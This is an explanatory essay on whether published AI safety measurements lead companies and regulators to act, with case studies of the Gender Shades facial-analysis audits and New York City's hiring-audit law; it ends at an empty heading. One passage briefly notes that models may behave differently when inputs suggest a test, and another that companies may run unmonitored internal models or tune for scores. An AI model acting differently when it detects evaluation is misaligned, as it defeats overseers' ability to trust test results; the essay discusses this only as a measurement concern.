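# Published AI safety measurements and whether they lead regulators, companies and others to act

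## How a test result can lead to a decision

AI safety measurement means testing AI systems and examining the companies that build them to find out what harm the systems could do and how well the companies guard against it. Universities, government institutes, nonprofits and the companies themselves publish the results as scores, letter grades or long technical documents. Publishers often want somebody to act on the results. For example, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies to create "reputational pressure" on them to meet higher standards. People can ignore a sound test or write a flawed one into law, so whether a measurement is good and whether anyone acts on it are separate questions.

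### Evaluations, benchmarks, audits and report cards

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does under set conditions. In a human uplift study, for example, researchers give some people access to an AI model, leave others with ordinary tools such as internet search, and measure how much the model helps.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare different systems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes its parts as a dataset, with labels that mark the right answers, and a metric that turns a system's answers into a score. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions much like those on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Wei (2025), a researcher at the think tank RAND, makes that comparison in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* and ranks types of tests by cost and realism. Multiple-choice benchmarks are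 the cheapest and least realistic. Questions with free-form answers rank next, followed by long tasks with many steps, and uplift studies rank highest.

Not everyone uses the two words this way. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" to mean a single set of tests. According to a footnote, other people call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

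An audit checks a system or a company against stated criteria, and the auditor is usually someone other than the maker. For example, an outside firm might check whether hiring software selects women for interviews at nearly the same rate as men, using a ratio set by law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for much deeper audits of the leading AI developers. Auditors would read governance records, interview staff, inspect the model's internals, and verify the company's own safety claims as well as its compliance with standards.

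A report card is a published grade or score that compares companies on their safety practices or openness. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

### What a model can do and what a company does

Evaluations and benchmarks measure an AI system, while report cards mostly measure a company's conduct, such as whether it publishes its test results or has a plan for a model that turns out to be dangerous. An audit can cover the system, the company's conduct, or both.

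A company can do well on tests of its model and badly on an assessment of the whole organisation. The model might refuse every dangerous request in testing while the company runs a less restricted version internally with nobody monitoring it, and no test of the public product would reveal this. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole organisation by one component tested in isolation.

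Conduct is also harder to assess from outside, because anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark on it, but anyone grading a company depends heavily on what the company discloses. The Future of Life Institute's experts used public material and a survey, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey. A low grade for one of those four could therefore reflect missing information as well as poor practice. However, ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, so the index partly counts a failure to disclose as a failing in itself.

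### The steps from result to effect

A test result leads to lasting change only if somebody publishes it, somebody with influence notices it and works out what it implies, somebody makes a decision, and that decision stays in force. Each step can fail separately.

**Publication.** The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found that companies tested their models voluntarily and could choose which tests to run. The EU's AI Act now obliges the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, but that duty does not in itself require them to publish the results. Outside testers usually sign a private contract before seeing non-public information, and Brundage and colleagues note that the developer can then substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

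Wei estimates that policymakers have perhaps a minute to read a one-page summary. Numbers help get their attention, because policymakers tend to prefer quantitative evidence, which looks rigorous and clear, as *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) reports. But Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, worries that audiences will slowly get used to increasingly alarming results. Wei sees a similar danger in a series of model releases that are each only slightly riskier than the one before, because the risk could grow a lot without anyone reacting.

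A minister who reads that a model answered 70 percent of a set of virology questions correctly, for example, still does not know whether the model would help an amateur make a weapon. The questions may not measure the ability they are meant to measure (construct validity), and the result may not hold outside the test (external validity). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Wei advises linking the number to a specific account of how harm would come about, a risk threshold, and something a government could do about it. Leicht thinks evaluations lose support as policy tools when they look like part of the AI companies' own publicity.

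A reader who understands a test result may lack the power or the wish to act on it. The forum essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* concludes that outside evaluations are not worth much until the law bans dangerous capabilities, since its author knew of no company that one had ever forced to do anything. This seems too strong. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The tests found safety problems, and developers fixed them without being forced to. The essay may still be right about larger and more expensive decisions, such as holding back a finished model, where a company has far more to lose by agreeing with the tester.

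A company can fix the exact failure that a tester found and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Reactivity means a change in behaviour caused by being measured, and it includes both real improvement and work that only raises the score. Keeping the test secret is an obvious remedy for the second kind, since a developer cannot train a model on questions it has not seen. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tried this in a computer simulation of AI companies, testers, customers and regulators. When the simulated testers kept their questions and scoring weights private, the gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks and widened on a few. The researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a forecast.

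The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds.

### Who can act

Seven kinds of actor can turn a result into a decision, with very different powers.

| Actor | What it can do with a result |
| --- | --- |
| AI companies | Retrain a model, add safeguards, delay or cancel a release |
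| Regulators | Order tests or disclosure, investigate, impose penalties where the law provides them |
| Legislators | Hold hearings, write duties into law, fund testing bodies |
| Customers | Buy from someone else, demand an audit in the contract |
| Investors | Withhold money or attach conditions to it |
| Insurers | Refuse to cover AI-related harm, or set the price by audit findings |
| Staff | Object internally, refuse to sign off, resign, go to the authorities or the press |

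The actors with the most formal power often know the least about what a model can do. According to Dave and colleagues, regulators cannot directly observe a model's capabilities and rely on public scores, audits, incident reports and news coverage. Company staff see far more, but Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a product early so that it ships on time.

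Customers often cannot judge a model's quality themselves, so they use scores instead. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, lists procurement specialists among the people who use evaluation reports. A large buyer that writes a test into its purchasing rules can have an effect much like a regulator's. Investors also look at scores, but according to Dave and colleagues, money flows towards companies that score highly, which rewards work on benchmarks without particularly helping safety.

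Insurers currently have little data on AI risks, and some exclude AI-related harm from their coverage altogether. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits could give insurers the standardised data they need to write policies.

### Why one weak step matters so much

Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Say that a tester publishes a given result with probability 0.8. If it is public, the chance that a person with influence notices it is 0.5. If that person notices, the chance of a correct reading is 0.5. After a correct reading, the chance of a decision is 0.4, and once there is a decision the chance that it lasts is 0.5. Each figure is conditional on success at the step before, so the chance of getting all the way through is their product:

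0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04

That is one result in 25, even though no single step looks very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a law requires action on results of this kind and raises the probability of the decision step from 0.4 to 0.9. The chance of an effect more than doubles, to 0.09, but about nine results in ten still have no effect because the law doesn't improve the attention or interpretation steps. Even a law that made the decision certain would raise the chance only to 0.10.

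These numbers are not based on data. They illustrate how one unlikely step limits the chance of the whole sequence, since a product of probabilities can't exceed the smallest of them. They also leave out things that could matter. A law that compels action might draw more attention to results, or it might make companies less willing to publish them. There is also more than one possible actor. If each of the seven independently had a 0.05 chance of completing the last four steps after a result was published, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 0.24 (0.8 × (1 − 0.95⁷)). In practice the actors read the same newspapers and watch each other, so assuming independence probably makes this figure too high.

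### Three uses of evidence

The only outcome in the arithmetic is a decision. Social scientists who study how governments use research have mostly concluded that this is too narrow. In *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, Alkin and King trace three broad categories of use. Roughly, people use evidence to make a decision (which researchers call instrumental use), to see a problem differently (conceptual use), or to justify what they have already decided (symbolic use).

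Most testers have in mind that their results will be used to make a decision, but evidence is seldom used this way. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives the American census as a clear case, because a formula converts population counts into seats in Congress. To show how rare such cases are, it cites an estimate that programmes with federal funding tied to proof of effectiveness made up less than 0.2 percent of non-military discretionary spending in 2011. A company that has promised to hold back any model above a certain test score has adopted a similar rule, although unlike Congress it can usually change the rule alone.

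Evidence can also change how people see a problem without settling anything. The sociologist Carol Weiss, quoted in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, wrote in 1977 that officials use research less to reach solutions "than to orient themselves to problems." For example, a benchmark might give legislators words to describe a danger they had not thought about, and a bill might follow three years later that never mentions the benchmark. A count of decisions would miss that effect. Weiss did not think the effect was always good, because the ideas that spread this way are often oversimplified or wrong.

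Finally, an official who already wants or opposes a rule can use test results to justify that position, citing whichever study supports it. The National Research Council quotes the view that officials who use scientific findings more often reinforce an opinion they hold than change it, and it notes that some organisations collect information merely to delay action. The Council is less pessimistic about this than many scientists, because once one side argues from evidence, the other side finds the evidence harder to ignore.

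These kinds of use overlap in practice. A single safety test could lead a company's engineers to fix a model, make a senator worry about AI for the first time, and give a rival's lobbyist a talking point. Weiss also listed "imposed" use, where a rule requires an organisation to apply evidence. The National Research Council suggests that this may be a variant of use to decide. A law that requires audits comes close to imposed use.

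### Did the measurement cause the decision?

Attribution means determining whether a measurement caused a decision or merely came before it. This is hard to do from outside because research mixes with everything else decision-makers hear, as the William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) points out. Three checks can help: the order of events, a comparison with actors who were not measured, and documents or statements that give reasons for the decision.

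In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory reports in March that one company's chatbot gives unsafe advice on drug doses, and the company corrects the problem in May.

The correction came after the March report, but if the engineers had already scheduled it in January, the report did not cause it. The test could still have prompted the correction if the company knew in January that it was coming. Brundage and colleagues think that developers who expect an independent review may put more work into safeguards beforehand. The relevant date is therefore the day the company learned of the measurement, which can be well before publication.

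The next check is to compare the tested chatbot with those the laboratory did not test. If the untested chatbots improved just as much that spring, something else probably drove the change, perhaps a lawsuit or a better training method that everyone adopted. If only the tested chatbot improved, the evidence that the report caused the change is stronger. The comparison can still understate or overstate the report's effect. Untested companies may fix their products for fear of being tested next, which hides a real effect. Or the laboratory may have picked the worst chatbot it could find, which had the most room to improve anyway. This check is often the weakest of the three for AI because there are only a handful of leading developers, whereas studies of disclosure in other fields can sometimes compare hundreds of firms.

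The remaining evidence is what people wrote and said, such as minutes, release notes, or a regulator's order that cites the study. The company's statement that it acted because of the report is good evidence, but an internal message from April is stronger evidence than a press release from June. The press release may be an example of justification, in which the company uses the university's name to lend respectability to a change it made for commercial reasons. If the company never mentions the report, that proves little, because companies seldom like to credit their critics, and the National Research Council doubts that even the people who use research could say precisely how it affected them.

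## Gender Shades: an audit that named companies

Facial analysis software estimates traits such as gender or age from a photograph of a face, whereas facial recognition software tries to identify the person by matching the face against other photographs. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research audited three facial analysis products. All three makers later released versions that made far fewer mistakes on the faces the old versions had most often got wrong. No law required them to do this, although New York City now requires employers to have hiring software audited.

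### What the audit measured

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how often each product got a person's gender wrong. They first needed a suitable set of faces, because 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the people in two existing benchmarks had lighter skin. A program could do badly on darker faces and still get a good overall score on either benchmark.

Their own benchmark consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that have many women in parliament and whose populations fall near either end of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Splitting both categories by gender gave four groups. The smallest,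 darker-skinned women, made up 21.3 percent of the benchmark.

The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company whose software is called Face++. Each company let outside developers send in photographs and get back a label, "male" or "female", and none of them had published accuracy figures on a standard test of gender classification. These are the shares of faces that each product labelled wrongly in April and May 2017:

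| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's product did only moderately better than a coin toss on darker-skinned women, but it was almost perfect on lighter-skinned men. The bottom row doesn't show such differences between groups, and Microsoft could truthfully have advertised accuracy of nearly 94 percent.

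The gap persisted when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap, but South Africans of all skin types had sat for portraits of similar quality. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on South African men or lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women. The researchers did not claim that skin colour alone was responsible. Face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training photographs might also have contributed.

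### Notice, publication and retest

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies a version of their paper that did not say which company was which. Seven weeks later, on 9 February 2018, The New York Times reported the results and named the companies. Computer security researchers do much the same when they find a flaw in a program. They tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish.

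IBM's Ruchir Puri told O'Brien (2019), in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*, that he "responded pretty much right away". IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, early enough for Buolamwini to present its updated results alongside the original findings. Microsoft took 189 days and Megvii took 190.

Buolamwini then wanted to test whether the new versions were better. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the three products again on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon to the audit because it was promoting its Rekognition software to police forces, and Kairos, a small Florida company, because it had publicly engaged with the first audit.

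| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on everyone, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.52% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 16.97% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.50% | 6.60% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.37% | 8.66% |

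Amazon's software mislabelled roughly 85 of the 270 or so darker-skinned women in the benchmark, and Microsoft's mislabelled about four. Amazon's and Kairos's products made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini say the three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, counting from when the companies were privately notified. The two rounds of testing were about fifteen months apart, which left more time for something other than the audit to affect the results.

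### Did the audit cause the improvement?

IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that the audit prompted their changes. Megvii's Face++ improved the most, by about 30 percentage points, but the company gave no comparable explanation, at least in English.

IBM's statement also gives the best reason to doubt that the audit started the company's work on bias. SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*, a New York Times article from January 2019, reports that IBM claimed to have been working for months on reducing bias when the audit came out. IBM had known about the results since December, so that work could have begun before or after it was notified. Sixty-six days is not long to gather new training photographs, retrain a product and release it, so some of the work had probably begun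 earlier. In that case, the audit may have brought the release forward or made darker-skinned women a higher priority, without starting the project.

Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group because nobody had published an earlier measurement of either company on this benchmark. The retest shows that they performed worse than the named companies in August 2018, but not that they had improved more slowly. If Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women had been 50 percent in May 2017, it would have fallen by almost 19 points, more than IBM's did. Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can't tell how quickly the unnamed companies improved. But they also claim that the audit reduced disparities much more in the named products than in the others, which the data can't establish.

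Buolamwini told the reporter that she had sent Amazon unpublished preliminary results about seven months before the January article, around June 2018, and had heard nothing back. When she and Raji tested the product again a couple of months later, it had not improved. This counts somewhat in favour of public naming, since a private letter alone produced no visible change. But Amazon had been given about as long as IBM had needed to improve, and Microsoft and Megvii, which were slower, would have failed a retest that soon after their own notice.

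Amazon had also faced outside scrutiny by August. In July the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had run its own test of Rekognition, and The New York Times' *Amazon's Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says* (2018) reported that the software matched members of Congress to photographs of people who had been arrested. The first audit had influenced Kairos, whose chief executive said that Buolamwini's work had inspired a more accurate version of its software. Kairos released that version in October 2018, and Amazon updated Rekognition in November. Both releases came after the retest, so the table doesn't reflect any improvement they brought, including any that the audits caused.

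The companies may have improved on the test without improving in general. They did not have the test photographs, which the researchers had not released to any company or to the public before the retest. But the paper described the benchmark in enough detail for someone to build a copy, and IBM tested the new version of its software on one. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent on darker-skinned women, a tenfold improvement. On the original photographs, Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97 percent, about half the old rate. Much of the difference arose because IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99 percent confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that some products might be tuned to this kind of portrait and do worse on other faces. Settling this would require a different set of photographs with a similar balance of people.

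The audit probably sped up the repairs at IBM and Microsoft and directed them towards the group with the highest error rate. The evidence that it affected Megvii is mostly timing. We can't determine from this design how much being named improved the companies' results.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the follow-up. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), responded in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His main complaint was that the researchers had tested facial analysis but people were drawing conclusions about facial recognition, a separate feature built on different technology. He also objected that they had used an outdated version and had not stated a confidence threshold. Amazon recommended that police ignore any match below 99 percent confidence.

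Finally, Wood reported Amazon's own tests. The company had run the new version's gender classification on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant differences in accuracy between the groups. In a separate test of facial recognition, it had compared parliamentary portraits with a million other images and found no false matches at the 99 percent threshold.

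In *Note to Press* (2019), the technology policy think tank ITIF sided with Amazon on two points. It stressed that facial analysis and facial recognition are different tasks, and that the press was writing in January about software tested the previous August.

Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises Buolamwini's reply to Amazon. She argued that every system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, and that police can use an estimate of gender to narrow down a search. She asked how many customers had switched to the updated software, since old versions often stay in use. She also noted that a program can give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

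Wood was right that a wrong gender label is not a false match, so the 31 percent is not the rate at which Rekognition would identify the wrong suspect. He was also right that the tested version was out of date when the results appeared. His argument about thresholds is much weaker, because it describes how Amazon wanted police to use the product. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's few publicly known police customers, told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later added that it used the software only for leads and that officers made the decisions.

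Amazon's test of 12,000 images does not fully address the audit's findings either. Amazon sorted people by ethnicity, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had sorted them by skin type because skin colour varies so much within an ethnic group. If the African Americans in Amazon's sample were mostly lighter-skinned, the test could miss the original problem. Outsiders could not check this because Amazon did not publish the details. In June 2020, Gomez (2020), a member of Congress who had been questioning the company for two years, still listed its internal bias assessments among his outstanding requests.

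Later in 2019 the US standards agency NIST produced much better evidence on recognition itself by testing 189 algorithms, which covered most of the industry. When the task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person, many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. This supports the researchers' view that bias in one kind of face software is a reason to look for it in the other, but it doesn't show how large the bias in Rekognition was.

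### Why a fix was easy

In early 2018, "Gender Shades" gave engineers at IBM and Microsoft a clear target. It identified a particular product and a particular group of people, and they needed to bring the error rate for darker-skinned women down towards the rate for lighter-skinned men. Managers, journalists and customers could understand the same numbers without technical training. The table compared three competitors, so a company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals. Buolamwini said she had planned on both public pressure and market competition. Later research on naming and ranking gives some idea of when such pressure works.

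People in the industry also knew roughly how to fix the problem. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all pointed to training data, and the usual remedy is to train on photographs of a wider range of people. Overall error on the benchmark fell by between 5.72 and 8.3 points at the three named companies, with no loss of accuracy for lighter-skinned men, who had almost no errors to begin with. Fixing the problem also made the products better, so this was an unusually easy case for voluntary action.

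The retest gave an outside check on what the companies said about their repairs. Without it, the only public figure for IBM's new version would have been the tenfold improvement that IBM itself reported.

Improving the data can harm people in ways that error rates don't measure. In 2019, partly in response to the audit, IBM released a million face images to help researchers make their systems work for more people. It had taken the images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), including Buolamwini, warn that well-meant audits of face software can harm the people they are supposed to protect.

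As Buolamwini pointed out in her reply to Amazon, a more accurate product may make some of the harms worse, since police could use it to track people more effectively. Retraining the software could not resolve this concern, because the question was now who should be allowed to use the technology.

### From error rates to police sales

Critics of police facial recognition quickly began citing the audits. Civil rights groups cited *Gender Shades* in appeals to companies, and then-Senator Kamala Harris cited it in letters to three federal agencies. In April 2019, 26 researchers asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Amazon replied that it had updated the software since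 the MIT test and had found no differences in error rates by gender and race, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology*. Buolamwini (2019) cited both audits in testimony to Congress that June.

In 2019, San Francisco, Oakland, and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned their own departments from using facial recognition. The audits gave supporters of these bans memorable numbers, but the ACLU was already coordinating a campaign for local control over police surveillance, and much of the case for a ban concerned privacy, which error rates don't measure. NIST's results cannot have prompted the three bans because the agency published them in December 2019, after the bans had passed. Members of Congress proposed several bills on facial recognition and biased algorithms but did not pass a general limit on police use.

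The companies changed their policies on police sales in June 2020, more than two years after the first audit. Within a few days of one another, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it. Large protests against racism and police violence were under way across the United States after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis.

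The error rates seem unlikely to have been the immediate cause of the announcements. Microsoft's product had misclassified only 1.52 percent of darker-skinned women nearly two years earlier, so on accuracy alone the company had the least reason to stop. In early 2019 its president, Brad Smith, was still arguing that a ban on all government use would go too far. Amazon had spent months publicly rejecting the audit's relevance to police work. Buolamwini and Raji published no new results in the weeks before the announcements, but the protests had made selling surveillance tools to the police much more damaging to a company's reputation.

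The audits probably still helped. By 2020 journalists, legislators and the companies' own staff had heard for two years that this software worked worst on Black women, so the connection between facial recognition and racial injustice needed little explaining. Without that research, the companies might have responded to the protests with other concessions first. That is an untestable guess, and the audit's effect on police sales is much less certain than its effect on the products.

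Amazon extended its pause in May 2021 without setting an end date. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, but in 2023 it took on a contract for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment. Microsoft had said its halt would last until there was a federal law on facial recognition, and Congress had not passed one by the end of 2025.

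## New York City's law on audits of hiring software

The companies whose software *Gender Shades* tested improved their products although no law required it. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, instead requires employers to commission audits of the software they use to screen job applicants and to publish the results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) call it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. A few months after it took effect, they found audits from about one in twenty of the employers they checked but could not tell whether the others were breaking the law.

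### What employers must do

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties for employers that use hiring software. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants in the city that it will use the software to assess them. The notice must also explain how to ask for a different process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, entitles the applicant to one.

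The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, after two delays. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advertisement or per applicant. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day.

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that says it gives the software's score and the interview equal weight therefore does not have to commission an audit, even if another employer using the same software must do so because it gives the score the most weight.

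### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply, and the tool advances 60 of the women and 80 of the men. The selection rates are 30 percent for women and 40 percent for men. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for women and 1 for men. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Auditors must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

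Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method may be discriminatory. The tool in the example falls below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no passing score, and the law firm Seyfarth notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers need not take any specific action on the results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, and keep using the tool without breaching this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

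### Missing audits

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to see what a job seeker could find. The researchers started with 568 employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates. They also included leading internship providers and employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study in summer 2023. Excluding businesses far from New York left 511, from which they drew 391 at random. In October and November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and job listings for up to 30 minutes.

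The students found audits from 18 of the 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Eleven employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample included employers already known to have audits, which probably raised these numbers. But the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices sent by email.

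These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit online might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance without knowing how many employers the law covers, and only the employers have that information. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Jacob Metcalf, a co-author of the study, said in an interview quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law applies to them.

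The published audits were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers have a plausible motive to withhold a bad audit, since a low ratio could help someone bring a federal discrimination case that would cost far more than the city's fines. The evidence that they do so is secondhand, but it is consistent with the mostly favourable published results.

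### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and had collected 116 audits, contained in 44 reports, by November 2024. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The city kept no public register, so the team had to search careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The law requires a new audit every year, but the team found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

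In this larger collection, 53 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because an audit reports ratios for many groups and counts toward the 53 percent if any one of them is below 0.8.

These ratios are hard to interpret. The law lets several employers pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no information about its own applicants. Auditors can also use "test data" when there are too few real records. In some of these audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results don't show how the tool treats people. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which often excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

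Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83 percent of the audits lacked this information for some people. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing answers could move a ratio. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* further applicants gave no answer, then the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

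if everyone who gave no answer belonged to that group. In the example above, suppose 50 more people had applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 60/250, or 24 percent, and their ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 110/250, or 44 percent, and the ratio would be 1.10 when measured against the men's 40 percent. On this assumption, 70 percent of the ratios that the team could check might really have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, as the researchers acknowledge. When they assumed instead that the people with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure dropped to 28 percent.

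*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) traces part of the problem to the city's rules, which largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from a vendor, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the software's inner workings or training data.

### The state's audit of the city

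The researchers' work reached the department, which reviewed 32 companies that Cornell and the ACLU had identified as having published audits. It found one problem. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, then checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Neither review covered the larger group of employers that had posted no audit.

The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff made test calls to its 311 hotline. Three quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells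 bias audits of this kind and so has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.)

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department relied on complaints and didn't receive most of the test complaints. Applicants also have little basis for a complaint if they don't know that an employer used a tool, or whether the law covers it.

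The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, more use of the city's technical experts, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. Citing limited resources, it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It chose to keep relying mainly on complaints. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation, but Timko and Schmidt report that it allows proactive enforcement.

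The Comptroller's audit got a much clearer response than the bias audits did. The Comptroller told one department what to change, and the department had to answer publicly. But it only promised changes, and the ones it refused to promise concerned the employers least likely to come forward.

### Who could act on a ratio?

Local Law 144 relies heavily on job seekers to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which is meant to push employers to demand better software. Even trained students struggled to find the audit reports, and none of the 13 distinct reports they collected contained enough explanation to guide an applicant's decision. Reports can omit the fact that a lower ratio is worse, and they give no figure for human recruiters, who might be more biased than the software. An applicant who needs work also may not be able to turn down an employer over a ratio of 0.75.

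One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. This is the clearest behavioural change in the study, but the duty to audit prompted it, not the result of an audit. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. Nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination, because there is no reliable record of which tools are in use or how their results have changed.

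### Illinois and audits of frontier developers

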